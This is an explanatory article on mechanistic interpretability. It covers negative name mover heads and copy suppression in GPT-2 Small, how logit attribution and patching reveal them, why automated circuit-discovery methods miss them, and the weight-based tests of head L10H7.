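# Negative attention heads and copy suppression in language models

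## Attention heads, logits and the direct effect of a head

A negative attention head is a part of a transformer language model that mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular next words. The best-studied examples are in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. When earlier layers already favour a word that appears in the text, one of these heads attends to that word and lowers its score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour in *Copy Suppression*. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow.

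### Logits and a test sentence

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The model first computes one raw score per token, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ_u exp(logit(u))

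Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their study of GPT-2 Small on one such difference. Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences like this one:

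"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right answer is "Mary". Mary is labeled IO (the indirect object) and John is labeled S (the subject). S1 and S2 are the first and second positions of "John", and END is the last position, here the word "to", where the model predicts the answer. The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and varied which name came first.

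They measure success by the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. But the correct name's average probability was only 49%, and since John gets so little, most of the rest is on tokens that are neither name. The logit difference does not measure the probability of those tokens, or detect changes that raise or lower both names' logits by the same amount.

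### The residual stream and the two halves of a head

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. Each consists of 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Most later work on these heads relies on the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. The final vector at END, r, is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

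Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head does two things that can be separated mathematically.

- Where it looks. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.
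- What it writes. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") multiplies the vector at each attended position by a fixed matrix, W_OV. The head's output is the average of the results, weighted by attention.

In symbols, with A_s for the weight on position s and x_s for the normalized vector there:

h = Σ_s A_s · W_OV x_s

Once the attention weights A_s are fixed, a head's output depends only on the positions it attends to. Two heads can attend to "Mary" with the same strength while one adds a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" and the other adds one that lowers it. An attention map alone does not show this difference. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models were copying heads, whose OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token they attend to.

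A head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer. Wang and colleagues write it as 10.7.

### Direct logit attribution

To get from r to a logit, the model normalizes r and takes its dot product with a vector belonging to the token in question, the unembedding direction W_U[t]. Normalization means subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation σ, and applying a learned scale and shift. All of this except the division by σ folds into the neighbouring matrices. Apart from a constant, then, the logit difference is r · (W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) / σ. Because r is a sum, the expression splits into one term per component, and the term for a head with output h is

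h · (W_U[IO] − W_U[S]) / σ

This is the head's direct logit attribution. It treats the scale σ as fixed, although σ depends on all of r and would change if h were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, which is to hold σ at its value from the undisturbed run. Each contribution is then linear, and the terms add up.

In an invented two-dimensional example, W_U[Mary] = (1, 0) and W_U[John] = (0, 1), so their difference is (1, −1). We skip the mean subtraction, so σ is the root mean square of the final vector's entries. If the final vector is (7, 1), then σ = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.

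| Component | Output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (9, −1) | +1.8 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| Head B | (−4, 1) | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | (2, 1) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Head A raises the logit for "Mary" and head B lowers it. A head that wrote (0, 5) would also score −1.0, but only by raising the logit for "John". A negative entry in the last column can therefore come from lowering "Mary" or raising "John", and one has to look at the separate logits to tell which happened.

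The same example shows how much error holding σ fixed can introduce. If we remove head B's output from the final vector, leaving (11, 0), and recompute σ, it comes to about 7.8 and the logit difference is 1.4, whereas the attribution predicted 2.2. Head B still counts against Mary, but by 0.2 rather than 1.0. This two-dimensional example greatly exaggerates the error because one head makes up a large part of the vector, but the error is not negligible in the real model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two calculations for every head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens each. On average, the attribution differed from the recomputed value by 49% of that value's typical size. In a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without the division by σ, the gap was exactly zero, so σ accounts for all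 of it.

That figure is a reason to be cautious about the size of an attribution, but it does not apply directly to the IOI task. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits on ordinary text. A change in σ rescales whatever quantity is being measured, so the error in a logit difference is proportional to the difference that remains, which may be much smaller than a raw logit. Wang and colleagues left out the scaling when they plotted head outputs against the name directions. They reported in a footnote that the approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar plots.

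Another problem arises when a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. Suppose one head adds (5, 0) and a head two layers later adds (−5, 0). Attribution gives the first a score of +1.0 and the second −1.0, although together they contribute nothing to the final vector. Janiak and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads, and showed that this can make attribution misleading. A negative score can therefore come from removing an earlier output or from opposing an answer, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

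### Direct and total effect

Attribution estimates a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits without passing through any other component. The total effect is the change in the logits when the head is altered and everything after it responds. McGrath and colleagues take both terms from causal inference. They measure the direct effect by attribution with σ held fixed, and the total effect by removing the component and rerunning the model.

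A head's direct effect can be larger or smaller than its total effect. Suppose head A has a direct effect of +2.0 on the logit difference, and head B, in a later layer, contributes −1.0 while head A is working. Removing head A shrinks head B's contribution to −0.3. The logit difference loses 2.0 but regains 0.7, so head A's total effect is only 1.3. This compensation is called self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count shifts in σ as one of its sources. The opposite is just as common in a circuit with several stages. An early head may write nothing along the name directions, and so have a direct effect near zero, but still supply a signal that later heads need to copy the right name.

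### Mean ablation, path patching and the logit lens

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes information that varies across those texts, such as which name a head is moving, and keeps what they have in common. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because setting outputs to zero had given them noisy results. They averaged over prompts containing three unrelated names, separately for each template.

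Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues reran the original sentence with that head's output taken from a three-name version of the sentence and all other heads' outputs held at their original values. The MLP layers and normalizations could still respond, so a "direct" effect in their experiments is one that doesn't pass through another attention head. This definition is slightly broader than the one in the attribution formula.

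The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's guesses typically sharpened from layer to layer, but cautioned that the lens shows only some of what an intermediate state contains. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

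### The IOI circuit in outline

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, mainly using path patching, and found a circuit of 26 heads that does the task in three steps. At S2, the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before. A pair of induction heads produces the same signal by another route. At END, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to S2 and pass the signal into the queries of later heads, which turns those heads' attention away from "John". Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mostly to the remaining name, with an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and copy it to the output.

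With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit is still incomplete, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. A simpler test supports the circuit's first step, detecting the repeated name. If the model relies on this step, repeating the other name as well should reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, with the wrong name receiving the higher logit in 23% of prompts. When the extra sentence was about John, the difference rose slightly, to 3.64.

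Two of the 26 heads, in layers 10 and 11, attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they lower its logit.

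## Direct attribution: two heads that lower the correct name

Wang and colleagues found the two heads in the first step of their search, which used path patching to find heads that directly affect the logits. They replaced the output of one head at a time at END with its output on a three-name prompt. This removes what the head contributed about Mary and John and keeps what depends only on the template. They then averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If the logit difference falls when a head is patched, the head had been increasing it.

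Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced GPT-2 Small's preference for Mary over John, and Wang and colleagues called these name mover heads. Replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased the preference. These two heads normally weaken it, so they were called negative name mover heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same procedure to a model fine-tuned for three epochs and again finds that the heads with the highest logit attribution are name movers and negative name movers.

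The result is close to a direct logit attribution but differs in two ways. Patching compares a head's output on two prompts, while attribution counts the whole output, including any part that doesn't depend on the names. Patching also lets the MLP layers respond, so L10H7's output can reach the logits through the MLPs in layers 10 and 11, and L11H10's through the MLP in layer 11. In principle, an MLP could turn a vector that doesn't count against Mary into one that does.

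Some evidence suggests that these indirect paths are minor. GPT-2 Small still did the task well when the team knocked out any single MLP other than the first. But knocking out all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so they clearly have some effect. To be sure of the sign, one has to examine the heads' own output.

### Projections and the negative copy score

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues computed the dot product of a head's output with the unembedding directions of IO and S separately, a calculation that involves no MLP. They plotted each result against the head's attention to that name (for John, the sum of its attention to S1 and S2). The more the name movers attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. The negative heads write in the opposite direction, so more attention to a name lowers its logit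 further.

The plot treats the two names separately, so it shows that L10H7 and L11H10 reduce the logit difference by lowering "Mary" rather than by raising "John". The logit difference alone can't distinguish these two cases. The heads would lower "John" too if they attended to it, but on these prompts they attend mostly to "Mary".

The plots show how the heads behave on IOI sentences. To check whether the OV circuit treats names this way in general, the team computed what they call a copy score:

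1. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. They multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if all its attention were on that name.
3. They applied the final normalization and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. They checked whether the name itself was among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that pass the last step. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. The negative copy score uses the same calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so a name passes if it is, leaving bias terms aside, one of the five tokens out of 50,257 that the head lowers most. The negative name movers score 98%, and an average head scores 12%.

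The 98% is strong evidence about what the heads do to names they attend to, but it covers a limited case. The calculation assumes that the head attends only to the name, so it doesn't show when the head actually does. It also ranks tokens without measuring the size of the effect, so a head with a perfect score could still have a negligible influence on the output. The names came from a list of 100 English first names. Early evidence suggested that the heads work against other words too. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, the negative name movers also wrote against the correct next token.

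An average head puts the name in its bottom five 12% of the time, compared with about 0.01% if heads ranked tokens at random. Some other heads must therefore also have OV circuits that lower the logits of names they take as input. These heads do not show up in the patching results, either because they attend elsewhere on these prompts or because their outputs are small.

### What a negative score leaves open

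These heads are easy to misdescribe from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a language model designs experiments and explains the parts of a known circuit. Because the model might remember the published answers, they asked two models to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. GPT-5 listed L10H7 as a negative name mover but wrongly described it as a "subject suppressor", a head that attends to the subject's name and lowers its logit.

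That is backwards. The subject is John, the repeated name. A head that lowered "John" would widen the gap between Mary and John, so removing its contribution would shrink the gap, but patching L10H7 widened it. The printed answer from the other model, Claude Opus 4.1, describes several classes of head correctly but omits the negative heads, which the paper's own reference table describes correctly.

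The misreading probably comes from the role of the S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from "John". In GPT-5's answer, the S-inhibition heads also directly lower the logit for "John", which conflates changing where a later head looks with lowering a token's score.

GPT-5's description fits some other heads, but not this one. In Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, Tigges and colleagues (2024) identified a head, L8H9, that helps with the task by lowering the logit of the subject's name. Another head in the same model, L9H5, hurts performance by lowering the logit of the correct name. According to Haklay and colleagues' summary of that work, both heads attend to earlier tokens and reduce the model's confidence in those that the residual stream already represents strongly. Both perform the same operation, and whether it raises or lowers the logit difference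 depends on which name the head attends to.

A head can also suppress heavily without getting a negative score. Suppose a head attends equally to both names and lowers each one's logit by 1.0. It contributes zero to the logit difference, so a search based on that difference would miss it, even though the head has moved probability away from both names and towards every other word.

A bigger limitation is that the negative sign partly reflects the choice of prompts. In every IOI sentence the right answer is a word that has already appeared, and GPT-2 Small very rarely prefers the other name. A component that reduces the model's confidence in the word it is about to copy will therefore nearly always make its predictions worse on these prompts. The same component would improve predictions on text where the model is about to copy the wrong word.

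The sign of the attribution also doesn't show what the heads are for. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge against mistakes that carry a high loss, but neither the patching nor the copy scores test that idea. McDougall and colleagues warn more generally that hypotheses formed on narrow tasks can mislead researchers when the behaviour doesn't carry over to other text.

### Circuits without the negative heads

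If the two heads lower the score, a circuit without them should score higher. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report scores for the 26-head circuit after removing the negative heads, both individually and together. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit.

| Setting | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.56 |
| Circuit without L11H10 | 3.13 |
| Circuit without L10H7 | 3.27 |
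| Circuit without either | 4.07 |

Without the two negative heads, the circuit separates the two names better than the complete model does. But leaving them out makes the circuit a less accurate account of the model, because in the model these heads reduce that separation.

Removing L11H10 raises the logit difference by 0.80 if L10H7 has already been removed, but by less if L10H7 is present. The paper gives two values for the intact circuit's score, so the smaller increase is uncertain. The stated faithfulness implies a score of 3.10 and an increase of 0.03, while the table of removals implies a score of 2.62 and an increase of 0.51. This is what one would expect if L11H10, a layer later, pushed harder against "Mary" when L10H7 had not already done so. Path patching could not have shown this reaction because it holds all the other heads fixed.

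Removing the negative heads from the circuit barely changes the usual faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues define this score as the absolute gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's, so lower is better. The full 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of the model, while the circuit without its negative heads overshoots by 0.51. Because the score ignores the direction of the gap, the two circuits count as almost equally faithful.

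Worse, a circuit that leaves out heads of both kinds can score almost the same as the full model. In an invented example, the helpful heads add 5.0 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.4, leaving 3.6. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the negative ones scores 5.0. If it also lacks helpful heads worth 1.4, it scores 3.6, the same as the model.

Something like this may have happened with the simpler "naive" circuit of 13 heads that Wang and colleagues built as a baseline. It includes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no negative heads and no backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full 26-head circuit's.

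The team tested the naive circuit for what they call completeness. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the model, then checked whether the two still agreed. The naive circuit failed this test, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads left the model with a much higher logit difference than the circuit.

A circuit that lacks only the negative heads should tend to end up above the model after such removals. The naive circuit ended up below it, so the test mainly detected the missing backup heads. This is good evidence that the naive circuit was incomplete, but rather weak evidence about the negative heads.

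The 26-head circuit passed these easier tests, but a greedy search found sets of heads that showed it to be incomplete, with a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model. Of the four sets printed in the paper, three include L10H7, and two of those also include L11H10. The sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

### Why automated searches missed them

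A person reading a plot can notice a head with a large negative bar, but an algorithm that keeps only what improves the score will discard that head. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with the ACDC algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another component's input. It starts at the logits and works backwards. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, here one with three unrelated names, and measures the resulting damage. If the damage grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A lower τ leaves a larger circuit.

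Suppose the algorithm measures damage as a fall in the logit difference. Cutting the edge from L10H7 to the logits raises the logit difference, so the change in damage is negative. That is below every positive threshold, so the algorithm deletes the edge. Consistent with this, Conmy and colleagues report that the algorithm did not find the negative name movers at any threshold when it maximized the logit difference.

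They preferred a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It grows whether the circuit is less or more confident in "Mary" than the model, so the negative heads are worth keeping in principle. In practice, at τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit of nine heads, all among the original 26, that left out both negative heads. Both appeared when the team lowered τ to 0.00398, but by then the circuit had 443 of the graph's 32,923 edges and included heads that the original work had not found, such as L9H2 and L11H11.

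Conmy and colleagues count these additional heads as extraneous. That may underrate the algorithm, since the 26-head circuit is known to be incomplete and some of the additional heads could belong in it. Even so, a user who did not already know about the negative heads would have had little reason to pick them out.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two other methods by how well each separated the edges of the 26-head circuit from the rest. It measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

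| Method | Using KL divergence | Using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance score | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Like ACDC, it optimizes the chosen measure, and both methods did much worse with the logit difference. The head importance score estimates each component's effect from a gradient and takes the absolute value, so a harmful head ranks as high as an equally strong helpful one. This method did slightly better with the logit difference, which fits the explanation that the sign of a head's effect is the problem. But only two of the 26 heads are negative, so the sign is unlikely to account for the whole drop in the other two methods' performance.

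Using a signed target can also lead to over-optimization. Some of the smaller circuits the searches found had logit differences above 15, roughly four times the model's own. Conmy and colleagues considered two fixes.

Matching the model's logit difference instead of maximizing it made the result depend on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was 3.55. Whenever the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, deleting a helpful head brings it closer to the target, so the algorithm removes components it would otherwise have kept.

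The other fix was to delete only edges whose removal changes the score little in either direction. On the IOI task, this rule recovered the circuit less well than maximizing the logit difference, even though it seems suited to negative heads. Conmy and colleagues settled on KL divergence as the least flawed option and invited others to build methods that find negative components at higher thresholds.

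### Methods that ignore the sign

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, avoided having to choose a measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, on the outputs of all the attention heads. It needed only ten prompts, half of them IOI sentences and half corrupted versions in which a third name replaces the repeated one. They then assigned each head's output on each prompt a code, the index of its most active feature. If a head produces many codes on IOI sentences that it never produces on the corrupted ones, it is probably doing something specific to the task.

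This count does not depend on whether a head raises or lowers the right answer, and the method recovered both L10H7 and L11H10. But at least 14 of the 40 heads in the predicted circuit are not in the original 26, which makes the result less impressive. O'Neill and Bui also chose the cut-off that best matched the known circuit, which would not be possible for a new task with no known circuit.

In their evaluation, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its output from a prompt with the subject's name swapped, rather than with an average output. The full model scored 3.55, their own circuit 3.62, and the original 26-head circuit 4.11. The original circuit includes both negative heads, so leaving them out cannot be the reason it outscored the full model.

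The swapped prompts may be the reason. When all the heads get their outputs from these prompts, the logit difference is −3.55, so the substituted outputs push the model toward "John". If a head outside the circuit normally lowers the right answer, its substituted output lowers "John", which helps "Mary". O'Neill and Bui did not test this, but the choices of substitute and prompts clearly matter. When Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template and substituted outputs from three-name prompts, the same circuit scored 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model.

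O'Neill and Bui describe their circuit as slightly worse than the original one on this test, since 3.62 is less than 4.11. If the aim is to explain GPT-2 Small, their circuit should count as the better one, because 3.62 is much closer to the model's own 3.55. They also report a normalized faithfulness, which is 0 for a model with every head replaced and 1 for the intact model. A value above 1 on this scale is also a discrepancy that needs explaining.

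Other work since 2024 has mostly ignored the sign when choosing components. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores the size of one component's contribution to another but not its direction, and cites the negative name movers as an example of components that this makes easy to find. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeats, ranks components by the absolute value of their importance and adds them from the top until the circuit reaches 85% faithfulness.

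Taking absolute values doesn't prevent scores from cancelling if they are added first. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a component can have a positive score at one token position and a negative one at another. If the scores are 0.8 and −0.7, adding them and then taking the absolute value gives 0.1, while taking absolute values before adding gives 1.5, so the component looks negligible in one ranking and important in the other. Cancellation across positions matters less for L10H7 and L11H10 in the IOI task, where their known effect is at END, but scores can also cancel across prompts if a head helps on some and hurts on others.

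The size of a score can also be wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping a component's output for its value on another prompt. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by the size of this estimate recovered 19 of the 20 heads that matter most when the swaps are actually made. L4H11, a previous token head, ranked 7th by actual swaps but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. A correction using second derivatives recovered all 20.

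Some researchers reject components with the wrong sign. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) looks for groups of heads that are active together, ablates each group, and compares the change in loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) with the change from ablating random heads. Ablating one group in the model OLMoE had a large effect, 5.64 standard deviations from the random baseline, but it lowered the loss instead of raising it. The paper concludes that a group which "*helps* loss on the relevant inputs" when ablated cannot be a real load-bearing circuit there.

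By that standard, L10H7 and L11H10 would not belong in the IOI circuit, although they are among the five heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer. The rule is reasonable if a circuit means the parts that make the model succeed, but it is too strict if a circuit is supposed to explain the model's actual output, including why GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a lower probability than its name movers alone would produce. The verdict also depends on which inputs count as relevant. McDougall and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, L10H7 lowers the model's loss by suppressing copied words.

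## Weights: what head L10H7 attends to and what it writes

On IOI prompts, L10H7 lowers the logit of a name that the name movers have just raised. McDougall and colleagues proposed that the head does the same with nearly any word in any kind of text. Their hypothesis, copy suppression, has three steps:

1. Prior copying. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
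2. Attention. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. Suppression. The head writes directly to the output a vector that lowers the token's logit.

In the example "All's fair in love and", the layers before L10H7 favour "love" as the next word. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector pointing away from the unembedding direction of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war". Similarly, in ordinary web text that reads "tourist area in Beijing. A university in", the earlier layers favour a second "Beijing", but the text continues with "Northeastern".

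On IOI prompts, the two name movers in layer 9 copy the word that L10H7 suppresses, which happens to be the correct answer.

Step 1 concerns the rest of the model. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about L10H7's own QK and OV circuits, so one can test them on the weights for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

### The effective embedding

Computing what the head does with "love" requires a vector that represents "love" at the head's input. The token's row in the embedding matrix W_E, which starts off the residual stream, is a poor choice in GPT-2 Small. The model uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the vector for having read "love" is also the vector for predicting it. In the discussion under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one participant reports that applying the unembedding directly to GPT-2's embeddings returns the input token almost every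 time.

That is nearly always wrong as a guess at the next word. Elhage and colleagues had shown that a model with no layers and a shared matrix cannot represent word pairs properly, because it would have to give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama".

The first MLP layer can re-encode a token, so McDougall and colleagues represent each token by that layer's output, MLP0(W_E), which they call the effective embedding. They compute it with the layer 0 attention heads switched off so that it contains no information from other positions.

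To support the choice, they subtracted W_E from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output, and measured the loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents. The loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. The MLP's output evidently gives later layers enough information about a token, and the raw embedding, if anything, slightly hurts the model's predictions.

### The OV test

Multiplying the effective embeddings by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding gives a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns:

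W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

Each column corresponds to a token the head might attend to. The column for "love" lists how much each token's logit would change if the head put all its attention on "love", ignoring the division by σ. The diagonal entry is the change in the logit of "love" itself. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column.

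An invented model with three tokens and two dimensions shows the calculation.

| Token | Effective embedding | Unembedding direction |
|---|---|---|
| love | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| war | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| and | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) |

Let W_OV turn any vector (x, y) into (−y, x). When the head attends to "love", it writes (−1, 0). The dot products of that vector with the three unembedding directions are −1, 0 and +1, which form the first column below.

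| Change in the logit of | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | **−1** | 0 | −0.5 |
| war | 0 | **−1** | +0.5 |
| and | +1 | +1 | **0** |

The diagonal entry is the lowest in the columns for "love" and "war", so this head suppresses those two of its three tokens. The diagonal entry is not the lowest in the column for "and", because attending to "and" lowers "love" instead.

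In the real table, McDougall and colleagues found that the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in 84.70% of the columns. If the head ranked tokens at random, the share would be 0.02%. The diagonal entry is in the bottom 5% in 98.86% of columns, but this is a much weaker condition because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens. Wang and colleagues' negative copy score had already given a similar result for 100 first names, and the new test extends it to the whole vocabulary, including word fragments and punctuation.

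McDougall and colleagues then checked the result on OpenWebText, an open replication of the data that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on. They took every pair of positions where L10H7's attention from the later to the earlier one exceeded 10%, and computed the direct logit attribution of the vector that the head moved between them. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the vector lowered most.

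The 78.24% figure is more convincing than the 84.70% figure, which weights every vocabulary entry equally, however rare. The 78.24% figure gives more weight to tokens that L10H7 often attends to, and it uses the vectors actually present in the model at those positions.

Others have since used similar tables to study other heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) develops a general method for inferring a head's function from its token-to-token table. If a head copies certain tokens, its table has large values along part of the diagonal. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), tables that include the first MLP layer also reveal successor heads, whose large entries lie off the diagonal, for instance from "Monday" to "Tuesday".

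Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, requires more than a negative diagonal. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head suppresses the tokens it attends to but has no access to the other heads' output. The paper calls this copy suppression, but the head can't respond to a prediction, so the first of the three steps is missing. L10H7 responds to predictions through its QK circuit.

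### The QK test

An attention score is a product of three things: the vector at the current position (the query side), the matrix W_QK, and the vector at the earlier position (the key side). McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding direction of one token as the query-side vector. It stands for a residual stream that predicts that token and contains nothing else. On the key side they used the effective embedding of one token. Doing this for every pair gives another table of 50,257 by 50,257:

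W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Each row of this matrix belongs to a predicted token, and each column to a token that might appear earlier in the text. They scaled both vectors to the length that normalization would give them, and dropped the bias terms after finding that they made little difference. If the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row.

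In the three-token model, let W_QK turn (x, y) into (y, −x). The effective embeddings become (1, 0) for "love", (0, 1) for "war" and (0.5, −0.5) for "and". The attention scores are the dot products of these embeddings with the unembedding directions.

| Predicted token | Score for "love" | Score for "war" | Score for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | **1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| war | 0 | **1** | −0.5 |
| and | −1 | −1 | **0** |

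Every diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so the head passes the test for all three tokens. The two tables can be combined to calculate what the head does on a text. Suppose the text is "love and" and the model is about to predict "love". The scores are 1 for "love" and 0.5 for "and", which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Averaging the first and third columns of the OV table with these weights gives −0.81 for "love" and +0.19 for "war", so the head moves the logit difference between them by 1.0 in favour of "war".

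In GPT-2 Small, the diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72% of the rows. To meet this criterion, the key for "love" must score higher than the keys for all 50,256 other tokens, whereas in an actual text it only has to score higher than those for the other tokens present. The criterion is also stricter than the OV test, which a token passes by being anywhere in the bottom ten, so the 95.72% and the 84.70% are not directly comparable.

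The QK test can also be used to search for negative heads. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head of GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the IOI task.

### Does the head just match identical tokens?

A head that only looks for earlier copies of the current token, like the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, might also score well on the QK test. This is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the query that represents predicting "love" closely resembles a vector for having read "love". At the end of "All's fair in love and", a duplicate token head would look for another "and", while a copy suppression head would look for "love".

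To separate the two readings, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the effective embedding, so that it represented the token at the current position instead of the predicted one. A head that matches identical tokens should then do at least as well as before. They also ran both versions on L3H0, a duplicate token head. The table gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is best. All runs used effective embeddings as keys and included the bias terms.

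| Query | L10H7 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding direction (predicted token) | 1 | 1,910 |
| Effective embedding (current token) | 78 | 2 |

L3H0 matches tokens well when the query encodes the current token but not when it encodes a prediction, whereas L10H7 does better with the prediction. This reversal is stronger evidence for the second step of copy suppression than the 95.72% figure is by itself. Most other heads resemble neither L3H0 nor L10H7. For the name movers, the best median rank with any choice of query and key was 561.

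The result is similar in the three-token model. When the query is the effective embedding of "love", (0, 1), the scores are 0 for "love", 1 for "war" and −0.5 for "and", so "love" no longer has the highest score. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for "war".

A median rank of 78 out of 50,257 is still far better than chance, so L10H7 does have some tendency to attend to copies of the current token. The comparison rules out this tendency only as the main explanation.

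The choice of key also matters. Using the raw embedding W_E as the key, with the unembedding direction still as the query, worsens the median rank for L10H7 from 1 to 166. Adding W_E to the MLP's output leaves the median rank at 1. Both results support using the effective embedding.

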